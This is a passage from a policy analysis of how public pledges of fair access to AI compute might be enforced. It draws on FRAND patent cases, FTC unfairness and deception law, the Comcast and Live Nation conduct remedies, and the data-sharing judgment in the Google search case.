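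In 1998 National transferred the patents to Vertical Networks, a start-up that some former National employees had founded, and gave Vertical a copy of the letter. By 2001 Vertical needed new revenue. In 2002 it told the IEEE that it would charge "reasonable" rates instead of the $1,000, and it began writing to manufacturers and suing some of them. The patents then passed to Negotiated Data Solutions (N-Data), a company owned by Vertical's former patent lawyer, who had known about the letter for years. N-Data refused manufacturers that asked for the $1,000 licence.

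The FTC (2008) voted 3–2 to accuse N-Data of breaking Section 5 and to accept a settlement. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2008) called N-Data's conduct both an unfair method of competition and an unfair practice. An unfair practice must meet three conditions, and the agency argued that N-Data met all of them:

- It causes substantial injury. Manufacturers faced millions of dollars in extra royalties, and would probably pass some of the cost on to people buying computers.
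- The victims could not reasonably have avoided the injury. They had built NWay into their products before anyone went back on the promise, and could no longer take it out.
- No benefit to customers or competition outweighs it. N-Data was charging more for the same patents.

The closest precedent involved Orkin, a pest-control company that promised more than 200,000 customers a fixed annual fee for life and later raised it. The FTC found this unfair, and a federal appeals court agreed in 1988.

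The FTC also gave two reasons for not leaving the manufacturers to sue for themselves. They had no contract with N-Data, and a manufacturer that can pass a royalty on to its customers has less reason to fight it. Judge Robart answered the first point four years later when he ruled that Microsoft could enforce Motorola's letters. The second applies to compute too, since a developer whose competitors face the same rent increase may charge its users more instead of fighting it.

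Under the settlement, N-Data had to offer everyone the $1,000 licence. It could sue a manufacturer that ignored the offer for 120 days, but had to include a second offer, at $35,000, with the lawsuit. After the deadline for replying to the lawsuit, the order no longer limited what N-Data could collect. This deals well with hold-out, because a manufacturer that waits for a lawsuit pays 35 times the price of the first offer.

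### The objections to N-Data

FTC Chairman Deborah Platt Majoras voted against the case. In *Dissenting Statement of Chairman Majoras* (2008), she wrote that National had deceived nobody in 1994, that the IEEE had posted Vertical's new terms on its website without objecting, and that only one company had ever paid materially more than $1,000. The majority disputed her version of the facts.

Majoras also objected to treating large computer makers as "consumers" in need of protection. The FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2008) replied that Section 5 makes no such distinction and that the agency had often protected businesses. If she was right, the FTC could not use its power over unfair practices to protect Anthropic or OpenAI, though it might be able to protect a small laboratory.

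Her most serious worry was that the theory had no limit. Companies often rely on each other's promises when they invest, so every broken contract might become a federal case. The majority answered that a mere departure from a licensing commitment would not be enough, and that the standard-setting context was critical. That answer makes N-Data easier to defend but less useful as a precedent for compute pledges, because no standards body chose SpaceX's data centres over a competitor's in return for Elon Musk's promise of fair terms.

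The other dissenter, William Kovacic, noted in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner William E. Kovacic* (Kovacic, 2008) that N-Data had said during negotiations that it would not litigate. He warned that an agency can relax its standards when it does not expect litigation. Kovacic was chairman by the time the FTC (2008) made the order final, and he cast the only vote against it. The order was never reviewed in court, so the FTC's legal theory remained untested there.

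If a provider doubled a large customer's rent at the end of a notice period, the increase would probably not count as unfair under the FTC's test. The injury could run to billions of dollars, but a customer such as Anthropic agreed to the exit clause with its lawyers' help and could have held out for a longer term. A small developer would have a better case, much like the one in Orkin, if it had signed up on a promise of stable prices and rewritten its software for the provider's own chips before the price rose.

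### When the promisor sells the asset

The FTC brought a case against N-Data over a licensing promise that another company had made two owners earlier. The Commission's majority feared that if N-Data won, companies with good reputations could make promises and then sell their patents to owners with no reputation to lose.

Data centres also change hands, as Colossus 1 did when SpaceX bought xAI. A buyer of a whole company normally takes over its contracts, but a buyer of only the building and servers usually takes on only the obligations it accepts. If SpaceX sold Colossus 1 to another AI laboratory, Musk's posts would at most bind SpaceX, not the buyer. Bankruptcy would make this worse, since American bankruptcy courts can sell a failed company's property free of many earlier claims. This matters to customers of some smaller cloud companies, which have borrowed heavily to buy chips.

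The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2008) required N-Data to honour any promise that an earlier owner of its patents had made to get them into a standard. It also allowed N-Data to transfer the NWay patents only as a complete set, to a single buyer that agreed in writing to be bound by the order, and required N-Data to file that agreement with the FTC 30 days before the sale. A compute pledge could likewise forbid the provider to sell the covered capacity to anyone who will not sign the pledge. If the provider broke this rule, the customer could sue the provider but might have no claim against the new owner.

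Customers can also change owners, so the pledge should state whether a customer's rights pass to its buyer. An offer that N-Data had made to one manufacturer did not count as an offer to a company that later bought that manufacturer, so the buyer got its own chance at the $1,000 licence. This cost N-Data little, because any number of companies can use a patent. But a compute provider that had promised a start-up low rent might object to giving Google the same rent after Google bought the start-up.

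### The Google and Motorola order

Google bought Motorola for $12.5 billion in 2012 and told three standards bodies that it would honour Motorola's licensing promises. But it continued Motorola's attempts to ban Microsoft's and Apple's products, even though Microsoft was already suing Motorola for breach of contract. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2013) treated seeking a ban against a company willing to pay a fair royalty as unfair under both parts of Section 5, although the agency found no sign that Motorola had meant to deceive anyone when it made the promises.

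The final order, which WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, has published, set a timetable that Google had to follow before asking any court or agency to ban a product:

1. At least six months beforehand, Google sends the user a written licence offer with all the main commercial terms.
2. At least 60 days beforehand, it also offers binding arbitration. If the user accepts, the user lists the terms it disputes, proposes changes and accepts the rest. The arbitrator rewrites only the terms that are not FRAND, and can require either side to put money into a blocked account.
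3. The user can ask a federal court to set the terms instead. Google then has to wait for the final ruling, including appeals.
4. If the user goes to court, Google can demand a written commitment to accept the court's terms and to pay the royalty from the day the case began. A user that does not sign within 60 days loses its protection.

Google could skip the timetable if the user was outside the reach of American courts, had declared in writing that it would never take a licence, had refused terms set by a court or arbitrator, or would not confirm within 30 days that it would accept FRAND terms.

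The FTC left the arbitrator or judge to define a FRAND royalty and regulated how the two sides behaved in the meantime, much as the EU's Court of Justice did two years later in Huawei v. ZTE. The American version is easier to follow because it has deadlines. Its fourth step also prevents what Apple tried in Wisconsin, which was to have a judge set a rate that Apple could then refuse.

This procedure would suit compute better than most patent remedies would. A provider that wanted to end or reprice a contract would have to put its new terms in writing six months ahead, twice the notice in SpaceX's published exit clauses. If the customer chose arbitration, it would keep its servers and argue only over the terms it disputed. The procedure would mainly need to add an interim rent, because the order protected users who paid nothing during the dispute.

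The order expired on 23 July 2023. Like N-Data's, it was a settlement.

### Can a broken promise be monopolisation?

Monopoly law is more attractive to customers than Section 5 because private companies can sue under it and collect three times their loss. Three appeals courts have considered whether breaking a FRAND promise can violate Section 2 of the Sherman Act.

The most favourable ruling came in Broadcom v. Qualcomm (2007). Broadcom, a chip maker, alleged that Qualcomm had promised standards bodies FRAND licences it never intended to grant, then charged higher royalties to phone makers that used other companies' chips. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia let the case proceed. It reasoned that companies compete to get their technology into a standard, and that a standards body that relies on a deliberately false promise may give the company that made it a monopoly it would not otherwise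 have won.

Broadcom only had to allege these facts, and the companies settled in 2009 before a jury decided whether they were true. The ruling is also hard to use because it requires a promise that was false from the start. A provider that intends to treat everyone fairly in 2026 but changes its mind in 2028 would not meet that requirement. The ruling would fit a chip maker that persuaded an industry group to adopt its networking technology by promising open access it never intended to provide.

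Rambus v. FTC (2008) made such claims harder to win. Rambus, a designer of computer memory, belonged to JEDEC, the body that set memory standards, from 1992 to 1996. The FTC found that Rambus had hidden its patent plans while JEDEC adopted features that the company would later claim to own. From 1999 Rambus demanded royalties from manufacturers. The FTC capped most of them at 0.25% or 0.5% for three years, depending on the type of memory, and at zero after that.

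The federal appeals court in Washington set the order aside. The FTC had found that if Rambus had been honest, JEDEC would either have chosen other technology or demanded a promise of reasonable royalties, but the FTC could not tell which. Judge Stephen Williams, who wrote the opinion, assumed without deciding that the lie would have harmed competition if it had kept JEDEC from choosing other technology. He held that it would not have done so if it had only kept JEDEC from demanding the promise, because Rambus would have had its monopoly anyway and the lie would only have raised its prices. He relied on NYNEX v. Discon (1998), in which the Supreme Court held that a telephone monopoly did not break the antitrust laws merely by tricking its regulator into allowing higher charges.

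Williams added that high prices tend to attract competitors. That is doubtful once a whole industry has built its products around a standard, and about 90% of memory production followed JEDEC's. The stronger objection is that the court made the FTC bear the uncertainty about what JEDEC would have done with the full facts, even though Rambus had caused that uncertainty by withholding them. In its 2001 ruling against Microsoft, the same court had been willing to infer that a monopolist's misconduct helped preserve its power.

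In the third case, against Qualcomm, the FTC did not allege deceit. Qualcomm sold phone chips and owned patents essential to 3G and 4G. It licensed the patents to phone makers but not to rival chip makers, and would not sell chips to a phone maker without a licence. According to IP Update's *Standard Essential Patent Licensing Practices Do Not Violate Antitrust Laws*, the trial judge found that refusing to license rivals broke both Qualcomm's FRAND promises and antitrust law. She ordered Qualcomm to change its business worldwide. The US Justice Department took Qualcomm's side against the FTC on appeal, as Mayer Brown (2020) noted.

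The appeals court reversed. By then the FTC had conceded that Qualcomm's conduct did not meet the narrow test for an unlawful refusal to deal, but it argued that Qualcomm had given up the usual freedom to refuse rivals when it made its promise to the standards bodies. Judge Consuelo Callahan (2020), in *FTC v. Qualcomm*, held that the FTC had not shown how a breach of that promise would shut rivals out, and did not decide whether Qualcomm had broken it. Qualcomm let rivals use its patents without paying, so long as they sold chips only to phone makers that had a Qualcomm licence, and Intel and MediaTek had both entered the market. She wrote that any remedy for a broken FRAND promise lay in contract or tort law.

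She also considered Qualcomm's royalties "chip-supplier neutral" because phone makers paid the same whichever chip they bought. The FTC thought the royalty worked as a surcharge on rivals' chips. As a simplified example, suppose a phone maker will pay $30 in total for a chip and the patent licence.

| | Royalty to Qualcomm | Price of Qualcomm's chip | Most a rival can charge for its chip |
|---|---|---|---|
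| Lower royalty | $10 | $20 | $20 |
| Higher royalty | $15 | $15 | $15 |

Qualcomm receives $30 in both rows when the phone contains a Qualcomm chip. But a rival whose chip costs $17 to make earns $3 in the first row and loses $2 in the second, even though every phone maker pays the same royalty.

The same thing could happen with compute. If Google charged Google DeepMind and every outside laboratory the same high price per chip-hour, DeepMind's payments would stay inside Google, while an outside laboratory's would be a real cost. A pledge of equal prices would not prevent this, so outside laboratories would also need a limit on the price.

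### Punishing a broken promise as deception

The deception part of Section 5 seems the best fit for a public pledge. In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, made voluntary AI safety commitments at the White House. Days later *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023) argued that the FTC could enforce them, as it had acted against companies that falsely claimed to follow a US–EU privacy programme. The article conceded that many of the commitments were vague but argued that some, such as the promise to test models internally and externally, were definite enough.

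Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a company acts deceptively if it says, omits or does something that is likely to mislead customers who are acting reasonably, and the point is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that any particular customer relied on the statement. A clause saying that the contract is the whole agreement does not bind the FTC, though a clause that contradicts the promise makes it harder to argue that a reasonable customer was misled.

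A blog post or a remark to a journalist can count as a statement. The harder question for compute pledges is whether they would mislead customers. The FTC judges a statement aimed at a particular group by how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. Companies that rent thousands of chips have lawyers, so they may be harder to mislead.

| Promise | Likely to mislead? | Material? |
|---|---|---|
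| SpaceX: "fair terms and pricing" | Doubtful. It has no definite meaning, and Musk later said that renewal might cost more | Yes |
| Nvidia: owning a stake in a customer will not affect how it treats others | Yes, if Nvidia was already favouring OpenAI or planned to | Yes, for OpenAI's rivals |
| Microsoft: it does not use developers' private data to compete with their models | Yes, if it does use the data | Yes |

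Microsoft's promise is the easiest to enforce because it describes what the company does now, so a single contrary practice makes it false. The FTC's privacy cases mostly involve false statements of this kind. A promise about the future is deceptive only if the company did not mean to keep it or had no reasonable basis for making it. A provider could also announce a new policy before acting on it, and then only customers that had already committed would have a strong complaint.

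Since 2025 the FTC has continued to pursue false claims about AI and hosting. That year it settled with Workado, which advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when tests put it at 53%, and with GoDaddy, a web-hosting company that had overstated its security. But in December 2025 it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, saying the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The Rytr case was based on what customers might do with the tool, while the other two were based on what the companies had told their customers. None of these cases concerned fair access, but they suggest that the agency would more readily act on a false statement about prices or queues than stretch the idea of unfairness as it did in N-Data.

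Even a successful case might give the customer little. A first violation usually leads to an order, with fines only if the company breaks it. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 for breaking a privacy order. That would cover about 13 hours of rent at the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic first agreed to pay SpaceX. In AMG Capital Management v. FTC (2021), the Supreme Court ended the agency's usual method of recovering customers' money in federal court, leaving it with a slower one.

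Customers may do better under state law. Many states have statutes modelled on Section 5, and some let private parties sue for triple damages. Kovacic saw such suits as a danger of the N-Data settlement, because state courts often follow the FTC's reading of Section 5. For a small developer, suing under state law could be the most practical way to enforce a pledge. The law in Texas, where SpaceX is based, would be of limited use because it excludes business customers with assets of $25 million or more and most purchases above $500,000.

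A provider that wanted the FTC to be able to enforce its pledge could publish a signed quarterly report of its prices, its waiting times and the share of new chips that went to its own laboratory. A case over a false figure in that report would be much simpler than one over the meaning of "fair".

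## Comcast and Live Nation: fair-dealing conditions under arbitrators and monitors

The FTC usually learns of a broken promise from the people harmed by it, and a case can then take years. In two large mergers, American officials tried appointing someone to deal with trouble sooner. In 2010 they let Live Nation, the country's largest concert promoter, merge with Ticketmaster, the largest ticket seller. A year later they let Comcast, the largest cable company, take control of NBCUniversal, which owned the NBC network, cable channels such as CNBC and a film studio. Each merged company controlled something other companies in its industry could hardly do without, and promised to deal with them fairly. Comcast's rivals could take disputes to an arbitrator, but Live Nation's customers had no independent monitor until 2020.

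### What Comcast promised

Comcast sold television to about 23 million households. After the merger it would own channels that competing cable and satellite companies needed, and it would decide where to put channels that competed with its own. It also had reason to starve online video services, which might persuade people to cancel cable. The Justice Department and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates television, approved the deal with conditions that lasted seven years. Three of the FCC's conditions concerned fair dealing:

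- A cable or satellite company that could not agree a price for NBCUniversal's channels could go to arbitration. If it was renewing a contract, it could keep showing the channels on the old terms in the meantime.
- An online company could buy NBCUniversal's full set of channels on the terms a cable company would get. Or, once it had a deal with a similar programme maker, it could demand comparable programmes from NBCUniversal on comparable terms.
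- Comcast could not disfavour other companies' channels because it did not own them. If it grouped news channels together in its line-up, it had to include independent news channels in the group.

Because of the rule about comparable programmes, the FCC did not have to define a fair price. If Disney had licensed its programmes to a start-up, NBCUniversal had to match the deal. A compute pledge could work similarly, letting a developer with an Oracle contract demand the same terms from Google. But the start-up first needed a deal with one big supplier, and a developer that every provider had turned away would get nothing from such a pledge.

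### How final-offer arbitration works

An ordinary arbitrator can choose any price and often chooses one between the two sides' offers, so both sides have a reason to exaggerate. In final-offer arbitration, which American baseball has used for players' salaries since 1974, the arbitrator must pick one side's offer without changing it. Under the Comcast conditions, the arbitrator had to pick the offer closer to fair market value.

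Suppose Anthropic and SpaceX used this method in the earlier example, where a new tenant would pay $4.5 billion a month and SpaceX demands $6.2 billion. If the arbitrator thinks $4.5 billion is fair, the result depends on how far each company's offer is from that figure.

| Anthropic offers | SpaceX asks | Distance from $4.5 billion | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.1 billion | $6.2 billion | 1.4 and 1.7 | $3.1 billion |
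| $3.1 billion | $5.8 billion | 1.4 and 1.3 | $5.8 billion |
| $3.5 billion | $5.8 billion | 1.0 and 1.3 | $3.5 billion |
| $3.5 billion | $5.4 billion | 1.0 and 0.9 | $5.4 billion |
| $4.4 billion | $4.7 billion | 0.1 and 0.2 | $4.4 billion |

SpaceX's original demand would leave it with the old rent, but asking for $400 million less would win it $5.8 billion. Anthropic can work this out too and raise its own offer. If both sides knew what the arbitrator thought, their offers would meet at $4.5 billion, leaving nothing to arbitrate.

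In practice they have to guess the arbitrator's figure. Suppose both believe it is equally likely to fall anywhere between $4 billion and $5 billion, and Anthropic offers $4 billion. If SpaceX asks for $5 billion, it wins half the time and gets $4.5 billion on average. If it asks for $5.6 billion, it wins only when the arbitrator's figure is above $4.8 billion, a one-in-five chance, and its average falls to $4.32 billion. If it asks for $4.6 billion, it wins more often but averages only $4.42 billion. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's best response to a $5 billion request is to offer $4 billion, so the two offers end up a billion dollars apart. The economist Henry Farber showed in 1980 that the gap between offers grows with the uncertainty about the arbitrator's view.

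He also found that the side more afraid of losing makes the more generous offer. That would hurt a small developer facing a company the size of Google. The developer would also know less, because other customers' contracts are secret. The arbitrator may be able to see those contracts in confidence, but by then the developer may already have made its offer.

Because each offer is a complete contract, a provider could also combine a very fair rent with a right to switch off the servers at a week's notice, and the arbitrator would have to accept or reject both together. The FTC's order against Google avoided this problem by letting the arbitrator rewrite only the disputed terms.

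### One arbitration and two channels

Project Concord, a start-up that wanted to stream films and television programmes, brought the first online-video arbitration. In 2012 an arbitrator chose its offer over NBCUniversal's. The FCC's Media Bureau reviewed the award that November and upheld part of it, but accepted that licensing some of the titles would breach NBCUniversal's contracts with other companies. A compute provider could use that defence much more often, since in a shortage it has usually already promised its capacity to other customers.

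Project Concord appears to be the only online company that took a case under these conditions as far as a published decision. That could mean the method worked, since final-offer arbitration is supposed to push both sides to settle. It could also mean that few start-ups had the comparable deal they needed, or the money for a hearing.

The rule about news channels led to a longer dispute. Bloomberg complained to the FCC on 13 June 2011 that Comcast placed Bloomberg Television far from the group of channels that included CNBC, which Comcast now owned. Comcast argued that its groups were too small to count. On 2 May 2012 the Media Bureau ruled for Bloomberg and defined a news neighbourhood as at least four news channels within five adjacent positions. The full Commission upheld the ruling on 26 September 2013, more than 27 months after the complaint. By then over a third of the conditions' seven-year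 life had passed, even though anyone could have checked the facts against a channel list.

The Tennis Channel had a harder case than Bloomberg, which could rely on a rule about positions in the channel list and did not have to argue about Comcast's reasons. The Tennis Channel complained in January 2010, before the merger, that Comcast put it in an extra-cost sports package while widely distributing its own sports channels. It relied on a general ban on discriminating against channels a cable company does not own. The FCC ruled in its favour in 2012, but a federal appeals court overturned the ruling in May 2013 because nobody had shown that Comcast would have gained anything by distributing the Tennis Channel more widely. Comcast therefore had an ordinary business reason for treating it worse.

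### Live Nation's promise to venues

A promoter such as Live Nation arranges an artist's concerts and often chooses the venues. Ticketmaster sells tickets for arenas, usually under exclusive multi-year contracts. The Justice Department feared that the merged company would use the concerts to protect the ticket business, since an arena that picked another ticket seller might lose tours to other venues.

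Under a court order of July 2010, the company sold the ticketing business Paciolan and had to offer a licence for Ticketmaster's software to AEG, a competing promoter. It also promised not to retaliate against venues for using or considering another ticket seller, and not to make its concerts conditional on a venue choosing Ticketmaster.

The Justice Department went back to court in January 2020. Its *Motion to Modify Final Judgment and Enter Amended Final Judgment* (2020) described breaches at six venues from 2012 onwards, the latest in March 2019, and withheld the venues' names to protect them. At one venue, a Live Nation promoter came to a meeting about ticketing and threatened to withhold concerts. The venue chose a competitor anyway. Live Nation had expected to book three or four shows there each year and booked none in the next twelve months. An executive at another venue reported that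 Ticketmaster's president had threatened a "nuclear" response, adding that "he would deny it if I repeated it". Live Nation denied the allegations.

It nevertheless agreed to extend the promises to the end of 2025, long enough for most ticketing contracts to come up for renewal at least once. The changes also addressed how hard the original order had been to enforce:

- An independent monitor would investigate and report to the government.
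- The company had to tell venues about the order whenever it began negotiating with them, and release them from any duty to tell it that they had contacted the government.
- Withholding a single concert was enough for a breach, and officials did not have to identify which one.
- They had to show only that a breach was more likely than not, instead of meeting the higher standard usual in contempt cases.
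- Each breach would cost $1 million, however many threats the company made to one venue during one round of contract talks.

The American Antitrust Institute, a research group that favours stronger enforcement, wrote to the Justice Department that February and, according to TicketNews (2020), accused it of repeating a ten-year-old error "while expecting a different result".

### The lawsuit and the verdict

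In May 2024 the Justice Department and a large group of states sued to break up the company, saying that it had violated both versions of the order. The trial began in March 2026. After a week the department settled without requiring a sale of Ticketmaster, while 33 states and Washington, D.C. continued the case. On 15 April the jury found for them on every claim, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. It found that Live Nation had unlawfully monopolised ticketing and large amphitheatres, and had unlawfully required artists who wanted to play in its amphitheatres to use its promotion business.

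The federal settlement would extend the ban on retaliation by eight years and limit new exclusive ticketing contracts to four years. Live Nation would also create a $280 million fund for the states' claims. A senior Justice Department official told journalists that the deal would protect venues that choose Live Nation's competitors, according to OPB's *Justice Department and Live Nation reach settlement over illegal monopoly case* (2026).

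Houghton's *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (2026) reported in late November that Judge Arun Subramanian still had to decide whether the settlement was in the public interest and whether the verdict should stand. If the verdict stands, a trial on remedies could begin in February 2027. Live Nation has asked him to throw it out, arguing that the states never proved economic harm to venues. Axios' *Live Nation and Ticketmaster lose antitrust case* (2026) quoted the company's statement that the verdict "is not the last word".

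### Why retaliation is hard to prove

| Conduct | Evidence | Could the appointed person find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Comcast asks too much for a channel | Other companies' contracts | Yes, once a customer files a case |
| Comcast puts a rival's channel in a bad position | Public channel lists | Yes, without Comcast's help |
| Live Nation threatens a venue by telephone | The memories of those on the call | Only if one of them reports it |
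| Live Nation sends a venue fewer concerts | Booking records, which seldom give a reason | In part |
| Either company is slow to help a rival | E-mails and staff workloads | Rarely |

Retaliation is harder to prove than a price difference, which can be shown by comparing two contracts and which the supplier then has to explain. Proving retaliation means showing why a venue lost shows, and concert bookings rise and fall anyway with tours, artists' preferences and competing arenas. Suppose a venue averages four Live Nation shows a year, with random variation. It would get three or fewer in about 43% of years without any retaliation, so a promoter that withheld one show would be very unlikely to be caught. If the average is 3.5, a year with no shows would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. Retaliation on that scale would be visible in the figures, but smaller punishments may not be.

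Barclays Center in Brooklyn hosted 23 shows in 2019 and 14 in 2022, after it left Ticketmaster, according to *U.S. v. Live Nation proposed settlement* (2026), a submission by NIVA, an association of independent venues. The drop looks like retaliation, and the arena's former chief testified that Live Nation had threatened him. But UBS Arena had opened on the edge of New York City in late 2021, which gave artists another place to play.

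The most convincing of the 2020 examples is a venue that switched ticket sellers twice. Few investigators will get evidence this clear. The venue discussed bookings with Live Nation about once a week until it chose a competitor to Ticketmaster, and then Live Nation stopped calling. A month later the venue went back to Ticketmaster for unrelated reasons, and Live Nation immediately began planning shows with it again because it was "back in the family".

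A supplier may not need to make a threat. AEG (2026), which owns the ticket seller AXS and wants the court to reject the settlement, recounts that a venue using AXS asked why a show had gone elsewhere and whether there was an issue. Live Nation's representative replied, "Issue? – three letters. Can you guess what they are?" Venues that expect to lose shows if they leave Ticketmaster may stay with it without being threatened.

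Bloomberg Law's *Live Nation Freezes Out Venues That Ditch Ticketmaster, US Says* (2026) reported the government's estimate that venues leaving Ticketmaster lost about five Live Nation concerts a year, worth $1.5 million. A competing ticket seller would have to beat Ticketmaster's terms by more than that to make switching worthwhile. NIVA cites testimony about an arena that gave up a million dollars a year by staying with Ticketmaster, which was the sensible choice if the government's estimate is right. SeatGeek, another ticket seller, put "retaliation insurance" in its contracts to reassure venues.

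Venues also have little incentive to complain. A venue that reports Live Nation risks losing more concerts and gains nothing, because the penalties go to the Treasury, as the EU's fines on Microsoft went to the EU budget. Ticketmaster also shares part of its ticket fees with venues, so some of them profit from the arrangement they would be complaining about. A monitor who waits for complaints will therefore hear about few of the breaches.

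The proposed settlement raises the penalty to $5 million. To deter a breach, the penalty multiplied by the chance of its being imposed has to exceed what the company gains. NIVA instead compares the penalty with total revenue, objecting that Live Nation takes in $5 million in less than two hours. In an invented example, Ticketmaster makes $3 million a year from an arena, so a threat that secures a four-year contract is worth $12 million. If one threat in five leads to a penalty, the expected cost of a threat is $1 million, and the penalty would have to exceed $60 million to make the threat unprofitable.

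A developer that rents servers from a competitor is in much the same position as these venues, particularly in the months before a renewal. A compute monitor would have some better evidence, though, because providers record when a customer asked for chips, when it got them and how long it waited for a repair. The monitor could compare a rival's waiting times with those of the provider's own laboratory even if nobody complained. But the largest providers have only a handful of frontier customers, each with a different contract, which is too few for averages to mean much. A rule fixing the order of the queue in advance would help rivals with waiting times as the news-channel rule helped Bloomberg.

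### Evidence that conditions can work

Comcast's history is the best evidence that access rules matter. A 1992 law required cable companies to sell the channels they owned to satellite competitors, but it covered only channels that reached cable systems by satellite. Comcast delivered its Philadelphia sports channel over a ground network, so the law didn't cover it, and for years Comcast refused to sell the channel to satellite companies. In 2006 the FCC estimated that this refusal had reduced satellite television's share of Philadelphia households by about 40%. Where the law did apply, cable companies generally supplied their channels.

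There is also some evidence about whether arbitration conditions hold prices down. In November 2017 the Justice Department sued to stop AT&T, which owned the satellite service DirecTV, from buying Time Warner. It argued that AT&T would charge rival distributors more for Time Warner's Turner channels, which include CNN. AT&T's economist, Dennis Carlton, studied earlier mergers and separations of programme makers and distributors, including Comcast's purchase of NBCUniversal, and found no significant effect on prices. The government replied that some of those cases had been subject to arbitration conditions. That weakens his evidence that such mergers are harmless, but it also means the conditions may have kept prices down.

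A week after the government sued, Turner voluntarily offered about 1,000 distributors seven years of final-offer arbitration, with no blackouts while a dispute lasted. The judge relied partly on this offer when he allowed the merger in 2018, and an appeals court upheld his decision in 2019. Unlike Musk's posts, the offer was made in writing to identified companies, with a procedure and an end date, and Turner could not withdraw it. But it did not cover HBO, another Time Warner business, which disappeared from the satellite company Dish within months of the merger.

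The FTC's 2017 review of its merger orders from 2006 to 2012 is also more favourable to conduct conditions than their reputation suggests. It judged that all four of the orders it examined on mergers between companies at different levels of a supply chain had succeeded. However, four is a small sample, and the FTC was assessing its own orders.

### The case for selling the business

Many competition officials still prefer structural remedies, which change ownership, usually by forcing the sale of a business (divestiture). Makan Delrahim, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division, explained why in 2017. He doubted that lawyers could write rules that would offset a merger's effects for years to come and said, "I don't think I'm smart enough to do that." AEG quotes his division's 2020 manual, which accepted conduct conditions alone only if the merger brought large efficiencies that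 could not be achieved otherwise, no structural remedy was possible, the conditions would completely cure the harm, and officials could enforce them. The department withdrew the manual in 2022.

The argument is that a separate Ticketmaster would gain nothing when Live Nation withheld a concert, so nobody would need to investigate why a tour had skipped an arena. Officials seem to have applied similar reasoning in 2015 to Comcast's attempt to buy Time Warner Cable. The Justice Department and FCC staff opposed the deal, and Comcast dropped it instead of getting another set of conditions.

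Divestitures have failed too. In 2015 Haggen, a small grocery chain, bought 146 supermarkets that the FTC had required two merging competitors to sell, and it went bankrupt within the year. The sale of Paciolan in 2010 did not produce a ticket seller strong enough to threaten Ticketmaster either. Divestiture is also slow when the company fights it. Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner* reported the Justice Department's argument that its settlement would free artists and venues much faster than anything the states could win. Houghton expects appeals to last into 2028, four years after the lawsuit began.

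For compute, the structural remedy would separate a provider's AI laboratory from its data centres. An independent data-centre company would have no laboratory to favour, though it could still double the price it charges a customer with no other supplier. Officials also have less opportunity to demand a separation, because Google built both businesses largely by itself. Without a merger to review, the government would first have to prove a breach of monopoly law.

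In May, the New York Attorney General (2026) filed a proposal from the states suing Live Nation that would make the company sell Ticketmaster and would also ban retaliation for a set period. A new monitor would see the company's records and its negotiations with venues as they happened, without waiting for a venue to complain.

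## Google's search data and Android Auto: access duties with security limits

A compute provider that wanted to drop a rival would probably give a reason, unlike Live Nation's promoters, who seldom told a venue why it had lost its concerts. Security would be the easiest reason to give, and it might be true, because a developer with careless security can have its models stolen. An independent party would have to check, which nobody could do when Nvidia dropped Megaspeed.

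American and European authorities have recently written rules for this problem in cases about Google. They ordered Google to share search data, but only with competitors that can protect it. The EU's top court also ruled on when a company may refuse, for security reasons, to connect another company's app to its platform.

### Who qualifies for Google's data in America

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and search text advertising through exclusive distribution agreements. In his September 2025 remedies decision, he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but ordered it to share data that rivals need to improve their own search engines. The court's *Final Judgment* (2025), which he signed that December, sets out the details.

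Google must supply two sets of data to "qualified competitors" at marginal cost, meaning the cost of providing one more copy. The first describes the web pages in Google's index, including when Google last visited each page and how likely the page is to be spam. The second contains the records of users' searches that Google uses for two of its ranking models. Google does not have to share its algorithms.

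Google must also let these competitors show its search results to their own users, on terms no worse than the best it gives any existing customer. That is close to the hard-edged reading of "non-discriminatory" that the UK Supreme Court rejected for patents. The right shrinks over five years. In the first year, a competitor can use Google's results for up to 40% of its American queries.

To qualify, a competitor must:

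- meet data security standards;
- agree to regular security and privacy audits;
- show a plan to invest and compete in search or search advertising;
- pose no risk to American national security.

Companies that make AI chatbots can qualify if one of their product's main functions is answering questions on a wide range of subjects. Mehta expected Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to have no trouble qualifying.

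Google proposed that the judge decide which competitors qualify. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Judge Mehta instead gave that decision to the plaintiffs, the Justice Department and the states that sued, because enforcing the judgment is their job. Google persuaded him to make every competitor requalify each year. The plaintiffs called this "unnecessary red tape" and preferred to audit a company when they became suspicious of it, but Mehta thought an audit would come only after a rogue company had misused the data.

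The fourth condition is the weakest because the judgment does not define a risk to national security or state how serious the risk must be. Officials could use the condition to exclude almost any foreign company.

### The technical committee

A committee of five experts advises the plaintiffs. The Justice Department chooses one member, a group of states another and Google a third, and those three choose the other two. Members may not have worked for Google or a competitor in the previous six months unless the judge approves. Google pays the committee's costs. The members can interview Google's staff and inspect its documents, systems and source code.

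The committee recommends the security standards, and the plaintiffs approve them. The plaintiffs also decide, with the committee's advice, how Google must disguise users' identities before it shares their data. The National Taxpayers Union, an American campaign group, considers this user data the bigger privacy risk, since Google must release it more than once and it is harder to anonymise than a list of web pages. Google (2025) argued in a brief that letting competitors pass the data on would endanger users. Under the judgment, competitors can pass it on only with permission from the committee or the court.

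Google can ask the judge to overrule any recommendation about what the judgment means or requires. But a competitor that the plaintiffs turn away can only complain to the committee or to Google's compliance officer, because the judgment gives outsiders no other rights.

If Google thinks a competitor has broken a contract for search results, the judgment lets it act at once, provided it tells the committee at the same time. If the contract covers search advertisements, Google must first give the plaintiffs notice and time to object. If they go to court, Google has to wait at least two weeks, and longer if the judge takes up the dispute. The advertising rule would suit compute better, because a developer would find it harder to recover from a mistaken disconnection than a search engine would from losing some of its results for two weeks.

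### The appeal and the first year

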